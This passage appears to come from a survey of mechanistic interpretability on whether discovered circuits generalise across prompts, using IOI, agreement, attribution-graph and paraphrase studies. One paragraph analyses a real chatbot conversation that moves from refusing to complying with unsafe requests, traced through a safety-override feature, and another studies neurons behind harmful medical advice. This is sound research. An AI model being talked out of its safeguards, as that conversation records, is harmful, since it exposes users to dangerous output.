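Some circuits come with a description of the algorithm they carry out, so researchers can write prompts on which the algorithm should fail. Wang and colleagues, who published the best-known circuit for indirect-object sentences in 2023, described its algorithm in three steps. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small finds the names, discards any that occur more than once and outputs the one that is left.

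Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts that also repeat the correct name. One version inserts "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. A longer version also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times. The algorithm produces no answer for either version, because it discards both names. If the model suppressed whichever name occurred most often, it would answer "John" on the longer version.

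| Prompt | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still preferred "Mary" on average, but less strongly with each repetition. The circuit's preference barely weakened, so it did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Someone who checked only the circuit's answers would conclude that it had transferred almost perfectly. A small denominator doesn't account for the score of 2.59, because the circuit's margin was 1.95 logits above the full model's on those prompts, compared with only 0.37 below it on the original prompts.

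Nainani and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers isolate a circuit, which they do by replacing every path outside it with an average value. The original prompts repeat only "John", so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the attention heads that detect repeated names, but no such path from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, the isolated circuit therefore gets no signal that "Mary" is repeated too. It suppresses "John" every time, which happens to give the right answer.

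The full model works differently. There, head 8.6, one of the heads that suppress repeated names, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as strongly to "John" as to "Mary".

Restoring the missing paths brought the circuit much closer to the model. Adding 10 edges for the second "Mary" gave a faithfulness of 0.77, and adding 20 edges for the second and third gave 0.79. The new circuits contain all 26 attention heads and all 110 edges of the original, so the edge overlaps are 92% and 85%. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

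That fairly describes the components but not the original circuit as an explanation, because whether the circuit behaves like the model depends on the few edges it is missing. The edge overlap is also high partly because the researchers made the new circuits by adding paths to the old one. The evidence that the heads are the same is stronger, since a new search for the most important heads found the same ones.

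The three-step description also needs a rule for choosing between two repeated names. The model did better when "Mary" was the first name in the prompt, and Nainani and colleagues found an early attention head, 2.2, that mostly attends to whichever name comes first. They leave a detailed study of this choice to later work.

### An adverb before the verb

A much smaller change can break a circuit if it affects the position where the model produces its answer. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B using sentences such as "The guard near the doctors". Their circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the subject's number to the last word, and eight neurons there that promote or suppress particular verb forms.

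To test it, they gave these parts their activations from the same sentence with "guards" as the subject. Sufficiency is the resulting change in the model's preference, divided by the change from actually replacing the subject:

sufficiency = (m − m_patched) / (m − m_replaced),

where m is the log-probability of the verb form that fits the original subject minus that of the other form.

| Change to the sentence | m | m_patched | m_replaced | Sufficiency |
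|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | −2.30 | −3.48 | 83% |
| "At the office," at the start | 4.33 | −3.02 | −4.31 | 85% |
| "respected senior" before "doctors" | 3.11 | −2.43 | −3.17 | 88% |
| "often" after "doctors" | 3.70 | 0.56 | −3.87 | 42% |

The examples represent groups of phrases, including six adverbs. Adding an adverb slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct verb form, so it did not make the task harder for the model. However, the circuit could no longer reverse that preference.

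The other rows help narrow down the cause. An opening phrase moves every later word, and extra adjectives put the subject farther from the verb, but neither harmed the circuit. Vocabulary isn't the cause either, since sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms.

Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the last word work only when that word ends a noun phrase. If so, the first part of the circuit may still carry the subject's number after an adverb, and different neurons may turn it into a verb form. They suggest testing this by keeping the earlier parts of the circuit and searching for new neurons at the last word. If the search succeeds, only the last step of the explanation would need replacing, which is a smaller correction than if the model used another route altogether.

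### Transfer in one direction

Yao and colleagues also moved the circuit's activations between sentences with different structures. Besides the original template, they used two with relative clauses, such as "The guard that liked the doctor", and a simple one with only "The guard". In each test, the subject of the sentence that supplied the activations had the opposite grammatical number to the subject of the sentence that received them.

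Activations from the other three templates worked well in the simple sentences, with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%. Activations from the simple sentences were much less effective in the other templates, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59%. A researcher who only tested transfer from the simple sentences to the other templates would therefore get a much worse impression of the circuit than one who only tested the reverse.

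Weak preferences can't explain this, since the model's margin was larger on the simple sentences (6.49) than on any other template. A more likely reason is that the circuit contributes less to the margin there. Ablating it removed 67% of the margin on simple sentences, compared with 76% to 86% on the other templates. In "The guard", the subject is also the last word, so no attention head has to carry the grammatical number from one word to another.

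Rai and colleagues tested whether a component circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour on another variant, and found one-way transfer in most of their pairs of circuits. Yao and colleagues tested whether the same parts carry a usable signal between templates, which is a different property, so a circuit could pass either test and fail the other.

### An intervention that seems to reverse

For anyone who wants to control a model, the most worrying result would be a circuit that has the opposite effect on a new prompt. Wu and colleagues found a possible case in GPT-2 small. They found a circuit for each of two agreement prompts, then ran each prompt with the other's circuit. They scored each run as the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones.

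| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of only 0.126. The circuit from the "teachers" prompt mostly worked on the "senators" prompt, but with the "senators" circuit on the "teachers" prompt, the model gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one.

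Wu and colleagues say this intervention was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. However, in the prompt they print, the verb should be singular to agree with "parent", so the negative score should mean that the model favoured plural verbs. The sign is wrong on either reading, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say exactly what the intervention did.

A more serious problem is that Wu and colleagues don't report a baseline, which would be the model's score on the contrasting prompt alone. When researchers run a circuit, they set everything outside it to its values on the contrasting prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. A circuit with no effect would therefore leave the model preferring the wrong verb form. A baseline of −0.22 would mean the borrowed circuit did nothing, while −0.05 would mean it pushed the model the wrong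 way. Without that score, the example is good evidence that the circuit failed to transfer, but not that its effect reversed. It is also a single pair, which can't show how common such failures are.

### Failures that an average hides

A circuit can do well on average and still fail on a recognisable group of prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such groups by examining the worst results for three published circuits of components. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 contrasting prompts, giving a million combinations. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's for each combination. This is zero when the two give every token the same probability and grows as they differ.

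| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Naming a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the indirect-object task, the worst results often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Their dataset has just eight objects, so other objects could cause similar failures.

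On the documentation task, seven of the ten worst results used the same contrasting prompt, which had a parameter named "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't appear in the prompt it was completing. The word could only have come through parts outside the circuit, so the circuit must leave out something that affects the answer.

The circuit for naming a later year held up better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. Those cases combined a late year, such as 94, with a contrasting prompt ending in 01. One would expect the largest divergence in such cases, because few two-digit numbers are higher than 94 and nearly all are higher than 01.

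These tests were harsher than those the circuits were designed for. The original indirect-object dataset changes only the names between a prompt and its contrasting prompt, but these tests could also change the place and the object. The extra changes probably explain part of the high averages. They cast less doubt on the patterns among the worst cases, which point to particular objects and words to investigate.

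How many prompts does such a search need? uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive the number for any percentile. In the simplest case, the worst score among n independent prompts is at least as bad as the true 95th percentile with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A test with 59 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst-scoring 5%. With 20 prompts, the chance is only 64%. These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of those the claim is about. Rewordings by one person or one language model seldom are, so their worst score may be a poor guide to how the circuit performs on users' own phrasings.

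Some later methods offer guarantees about the circuits they find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a discovery method on many random subsets of the data and keeps the components selected consistently across them. In both image models and GPT-2, adding this step to existing methods produced smaller circuits that worked better on unfamiliar data. The guarantee is that the method would select the same components if the dataset changed somewhat, so a circuit could still do badly on a particular new prompt.

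*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits whose output provably stays within a distance δ of the model's for every input within a distance ε of the tested ones. This guarantee suits small numerical changes, such as slight noise in an image. A paraphrase replaces whole words and often changes the length of the prompt, so it would usually be farther than ε from the tested prompt.

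### Changes in attention that the graph leaves out

For feature circuits, frozen attention adds another cause of failure. A longer prompt gives each attention head more words to choose from. Suppose a head gives the key word a score of 5 and ten other words a score of 2 each. After the usual exponential weighting, the key word gets

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10e²) = 67%

of the attention. With 100 other words, it gets 17%. An edge that depends on this head would shrink to a quarter of its former size, even if every feature at the key word stayed the same. The new graph would contain the weaker edge but no explanation for it.

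The extension by Kamath and colleagues can help. It splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + bias and error terms,

where aᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, aⱼ and dⱼ are those of a feature at the other position, and W is a fixed matrix for the head. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

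In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features at the word "banana" feed into both answers, but the attention heads, rather than differences in those features, explain why the answers differ. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to the attention calculation changed the answer to "No".

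The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Comparing only features would miss this similarity, because graphs about fruit and arithmetic would share few specific features. It could also make a reordered multiple-choice question seem to use a different mechanism. If the correct option moves from B to A, a graph that doesn't explain attention replaces an edge from "B" with an edge from "A". If the graphs do explain attention, both should include a "correct answer" feature that draws attention to the right option.

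A head's attention to one word also depends on the scores of all the others, and with this method researchers still have to look for those competing effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders to keep each head's contribution separate. They warn that this can make the graph's connections through MLP layers highly specific to the prompt, so the graph may explain attention better but everything else less generally.

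Other heads can also compensate for an intervention. To stop Haiku from repeating the name "Sally", the researchers had to change the input to about 3% to 10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. An intervention that works with frozen attention may therefore fail when attention is not frozen.

### Long prompts and conversations

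Long prompts also make graphs too large to compare by hand, because every token adds its own features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens. With 128 active features per token at each of four layers, the graph can have 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 feature nodes.

They solve this by averaging the model's activations over each turn and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The same conversation then has 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 nodes. Averaging also removes the need to match token positions across paraphrases, since each feature describes a whole turn.

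Der and colleagues used the method on a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. The chatbot first refuses requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. The researchers ran the transcript through another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and traced the nonsense back through a feature for attempts to override safety rules to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. In a graph made from ordinary features, the tracing led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The researchers chose the path through the graph by hand, so the example shows what the method can suggest but doesn't prove why the conversation went wrong. The graph also describes how Qwen processed the transcript, not how the original chatbot produced its replies.

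Averaging discards details that many circuits depend on. A language model asked to match a list of features to one of ten texts succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with the best list of ordinary features. Two prompts that differ only in one name might look almost the same after averaging, even if the name determines the answer. The method is better suited to studying tone, topic or refusal than to tracing the steps a model takes from Dallas to Austin.

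The connections are also less reliable. Der and colleagues strengthened features in 300 conversations and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. Nearly all the effects had the predicted sign, but their sizes matched the predictions less well for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones. For every type of feature, the match worsened as conversations grew longer.

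Long prompts can also make an overlap score misleading. In another test, Der and colleagues put twelve unrelated instructions before a question that concerned only one of them. The relevant instruction's share of the twelve instructions' total influence was always higher than with a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. For a multiplication question, the mathematics instruction's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0% with turn-averaged features. Two different questions after the same long introduction could therefore have very similar graphs, mostly because of the introduction. Comparing how each question changes the graph from that of a neutral request would show more about how the model handles the question.

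## Finding and reporting a circuit over many prompts

The tests so far start from one traced prompt and move on to others. Researchers can also use many prompts from the start, by averaging scores across prompts, favouring features that recur, keeping the best of several circuits or counting how often each feature appears. Each method discards some information about individual prompts, which limits what we can learn about transfer from the resulting circuit.

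### An average can merge two mechanisms

Most searches for a task's circuit average each part's score over a dataset and keep the parts with the highest averages. This reduces noise but rests on the assumption that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested a case where that assumption is false by searching for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B over an equal mix of addition problems and "entity binding" prompts, which are questions about what a particular box contains.

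| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's prompts, so the tasks probably rely on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit works on both because it contains parts of each. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores could conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks. A dataset of rewordings could lead to the same mistake if different wordings activate different circuits.

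Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the data, but this would miss the mixture, as would a split-half test. Rai and colleagues instead score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores before averaging, and find one circuit per cluster. The circuits for different clusters had distinct patterns of faithfulness, but the researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, not as proof of them.

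The clusters also depend on how finely researchers describe each circuit. Franco and colleagues found that indirect-object prompts separated more clearly by template when the team compared circuits by their edges instead of their components, and even more clearly when it included the direction each edge used. In the Gemma model they tested, neither name order nor surface wording fully explained the groups.

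Another remedy is to return to the individual prompts after averaging. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a way to do this for problems written in digits or in words. The researchers average each neuron's score over the problems in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and call the top 1% of neurons the numeric circuit. For each problem in another format, they then compute

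loading = the sum of that problem's scores over the neurons in the numeric circuit.

Two formats can have the same average loading even if the model uses the circuit moderately on every problem in one format, but heavily on half the problems in the other and not at all on the rest. The individual loadings show this difference, and the researchers found that these loadings predict which problems the model answers correctly.

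### Favouring features that recur

*Circuit-Diff* includes a tool for combining several wordings of one fact. Its main method edits a fact in the model, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compares the attribution graphs before and after the edit. Each feature gets a score for how much its role changed, and a direction that depends on whether its activation rose or fell. To combine m wordings, Friedman and Song, who developed the tool, take four steps:

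- They add up the feature's scores over all token positions in each prompt, since positions differ between wordings.
- They divide the total by the median for that prompt, to make prompts comparable.
- They discard the feature if its activation rises on some prompts and falls on others.
- They combine its normalised scores s₁ to sₘ with a power mean:

pooled score = ((s₁^ρ + … + sₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ).

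They use ρ = ½ to favour features that recur across wordings and ρ = 2 to favour features that change strongly on any one wording. The three invented features below have the same ordinary average but different pooled scores.

| Scores on four wordings | Ordinary average | ρ = ½ | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

For the last feature, the square roots are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and squaring it gives 0.25. With ρ = 2, the squares are 16, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 4, and the square root of that is 2.

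A high score with ρ = ½ still doesn't guarantee that a feature recurs. A feature that scores 100 on one wording and 0 on three others would get a pooled score of 6.25 and outrank one that scores 1 on all four. It therefore helps to publish both the pooled score of each feature and the number of prompts on which it appears.

The rule about direction also becomes stricter as researchers add prompts. If a feature has a 5% chance of reversing direction on any one wording, the rule discards it about 40% of the time with ten wordings, even if the reversals are tiny. The median can also distort scores, because a wording that activates many weak features has a lower median, which raises the normalised scores of its other features. Friedman and Song released the tool without evaluating it, so they don't show that its features transfer better than those chosen by an ordinary average.

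Positive and negative scores can cancel when added up over positions. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in image generators, adds them up only after searching for each feature's sources, so that a source whose effects cancel can still enter the graph.

Features can also recur because of the experimental method. Friedman and Song counted how often each feature ranked near the top across 25 edits. A feature that responds to places in Paris ranked near the top in four edits, all involving French facts. Another ranked near the top in 12 largely unrelated edits and was active at the layer and word where the editing method makes its changes, so it probably reflects the editing rather than any particular fact. Similarly, in an ordinary paraphrase test, a feature that responds to the question format could recur just because the prompts share that format.

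### Keeping the most faithful circuit

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses paraphrases to better explain a model's answer to one question. Wu and Barez think noise in the gradients often makes a search on a single prompt select the wrong edges. For multiple-choice questions, they ask GPT-4o for nine rewordings and find a circuit of the same size on the original and each rewording. They then test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one that best matches the full model.

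Their measure of the match is

1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1),

where m(G) is the full model's answer margin, m(C) is the circuit's and m(∅) is the full model's on a contrasting prompt. A perfect match scores 1, and a circuit loses as much for overshooting the model's margin as for falling short of it.

On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the best of ten circuits in Llama 3.2 1B scored about 0.6 on average with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total. Circuits found on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach that score. Averaging the edge scores over all ten versions of the question was no better than using the original alone, perhaps because averaging gives less weight to edges that matter only for the original wording.

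Wu and Barez use looser "paraphrases" in their other tasks. For arithmetic, they reorder the numbers. For indirect-object sentences, they use other sentences from the dataset, so those results are more about similar prompts than rewordings.

The best circuit's score doesn't show whether the other circuits agree with it. If nine circuits score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the best score is 0.9 even though nine of the ten versions gave a poor explanation. The best score also tends to rise as more circuits are tried, even if the circuits are no better. If each circuit has an independent 10% chance of being faithful, the chance of finding at least one faithful circuit is 10% with one circuit and 65% with ten.

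In this example, the second circuit adds 9 percentage points to the chance of success, but the tenth adds only about 4. Wu and Barez also found that each extra paraphrase helped less, which they attribute to overlapping information in the paraphrases. Overlap may be part of the reason, but we would expect the gains to shrink even if the circuits had nothing in common.

Chance doesn't explain the main result. When Wu and Barez kept the best of ten random circuits for astronomy questions, the score stayed near 0.2 for circuits of up to 50,000 edges. Over a range of larger sizes, the best random circuit scored higher than the circuit found on the original question alone. Adding random noise to the original question's edge scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, although paraphrases worked better. Some of the benefit therefore comes from trying several slightly different circuits,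 even without rewording the question.

Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges for one indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small. One came from the original prompt, five from other prompts and one from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas random circuits of this size would share almost none. This supports the idea of a common core, but 66 edges are only 13% of each circuit. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt. Across prompts, the average Jaccard overlap was around 0.3, so two circuits of equal size share a little under half of their edges.

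The best circuit can still help explain the original answer. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, Wu and Barez zeroed the gender-related features they found in the best and worst of ten circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. Supporting a claim about other wordings also requires scoring the best circuit on rewordings not used to find or choose it. Publishing the scores of all ten circuits would also show whether the best one was typical.

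### Counting features and comparing prompts

Graphs for similar questions are hard to combine because they usually explain different answers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* avoids this with "concept-targeted attribution", which traces every prompt to the same endpoint, the score of a linear probe.

Palit, Draye and colleagues, who developed the method, found that the most predictive features recur 6 to 21 times as often as random ones, but that ratio doesn't show how common they are. If a random feature appears in 2 of 100 graphs, one that is six times as common appears in only 12. For truthfulness, three informative features were each active on just 14 to 21 prompts but changed the probe's score sharply on those prompts. Counting the prompts on which a feature appears gives such features little weight, and averaging a feature's effect over all prompts can make them look the same as features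 that have a weak effect on every prompt.

Counting the graphs a feature appears in also doesn't show what the feature detects. One feature appeared in 71 graphs for questions that require reasoning and in none for questions that require only memory. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect a style of question rather than reasoning. The two sets of questions came from different datasets, so they probably differ in style.

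The common endpoint also has a drawback, because features that recur across concept graphs may have little to do with how the model answers. In Gemma-2 2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graphs lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the model's next word. Removing those found only in ordinary output graphs changed the next word every time and barely affected the probe's score.

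Researchers can also count how often a step recurs, even if its features vary. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features in each graph into labelled groups. On questions like the one about Dallas, the annotating model found a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 graphs. This fits the two-step account, but a Texas group could also appear just because the prompt names a Texan city, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model under study uses that group.

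*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups neurons across prompts by the input words that affect them and the outputs they promote. It averages the similarity of two neurons only over prompts where both survive pruning. Two neurons that survive together on one prompt can therefore look as similar as two that do so on every prompt, so the groups don't show how often their members recur across prompts.

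Arora and colleagues also used the differences between prompts. They traced about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous medical advice. For each group of neurons, they measured the correlation across variants between the group's attribution and how often the variant elicited such advice. They then changed the group's activations on the original prompt, where 28% of answers were harmful without intervention.

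| Group's label | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful answers, group set to zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |

The first two groups have the effects that their correlations suggest, but the last two have the opposite effects. Across the variants, higher attribution to these two groups correlates with safer advice, yet setting either one to zero eliminated the harmful answers. Arora and colleagues think the last group helps the model follow instructions in general. A correlation across 150 prompts can therefore suggest the opposite of a group's effect on one of them. The researchers intervened only on the original prompt, so the effects might differ on the variants.

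### A model report

This example is invented, but a small study could produce similar results. A researcher traces the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in a small open model and finds eight features labelled "Texas". The researcher expects them to matter for rewordings of the prompt and for other prompts about Texas, but not for prompts about other states.

Before the test, the researcher writes ten rewordings of the original prompt and ten neighbouring questions. The neighbouring questions keep the original template, with five about other Texan cities and five about cities in other states. Five unrelated questions of similar length serve as a low baseline for overlap. A prompt is eligible if the model answers correctly with a margin of at least 1 logit. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between prompts' sets of the 200 most influential features, regardless of position.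 An intervention's effect is the share of the answer margin it removes.

| | Rewordings | Other Texan cities | Other states | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written / eligible | 10 / 8 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Overlap with the original graph, median (range) | 0.41 (0.22 to 0.52) | 0.56 (0.51 to 0.60) | 0.45 (0.40 to 0.49) | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.26) |
| Predicted effect of zeroing the Texas features | At least 0.3 | At least 0.3 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
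| Measured effect, median (range) | 0.44 (0.05 to 0.58) | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.49) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Prompts that match the prediction | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Control: eight random features, median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Control: eight features of equal influence, median | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Control: Texas features with values from a question about another state, median | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

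On the original prompt, where the researcher chose the features, zeroing them removed 0.62 of the margin.

The circuits for the rewordings overlap with the original circuit much more than those for unrelated questions do, and far more than the 0.01 expected by chance if there were 10,000 candidate features. But they overlap slightly less than the circuits for questions that keep the template and change the state. Interventions show that the Texas features matter for most rewordings and hardly at all for other states, so overlap alone could overstate the importance of wording relative to the state.

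The last control gives the Texas features the values they take on a question about another state. This lowers the margin almost as much as zeroing them, so the features carry something that differs between states. That helps rule out a constant signal like the one Yavuz found in capital questions.

The report should also list every exclusion and failure:

- "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" was ineligible because the model answered "Texas".
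- "The seat of government of Dallas's state is" was ineligible because the margin was only 0.4.
- "The capital of the state containing Lubbock is", one of the questions about other Texan cities, was ineligible because the model answered "Lubbock".
- "Name the capital of the state where Dallas is:" failed with an effect of 0.05. Six of the eight features were inactive, and the new graph contained other Texas features.
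- "Dallas's state capital is" failed with an effect of 0.18. All eight features were active, but the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" were stronger than in the original graph.

The first failure may be due to feature splitting, which the researcher could check by zeroing the new Texas features. The second suggests that the model relied more on its shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If so, the original explanation fits that wording less well.

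Six of eight is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%, even assuming the rewordings are a random sample.

The strongest claim these results support is that zeroing eight Texas features chosen on one prompt removed at least 30% of the answer margin on six of eight eligible rewordings and on all four eligible questions about other Texan cities, but less than 10% on five questions about other states.

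They don't show that the model first identifies the state and then recalls its capital. To test that, the researcher could replace the Texas features with California features in each rewording, at a strength fixed in advance, and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento".
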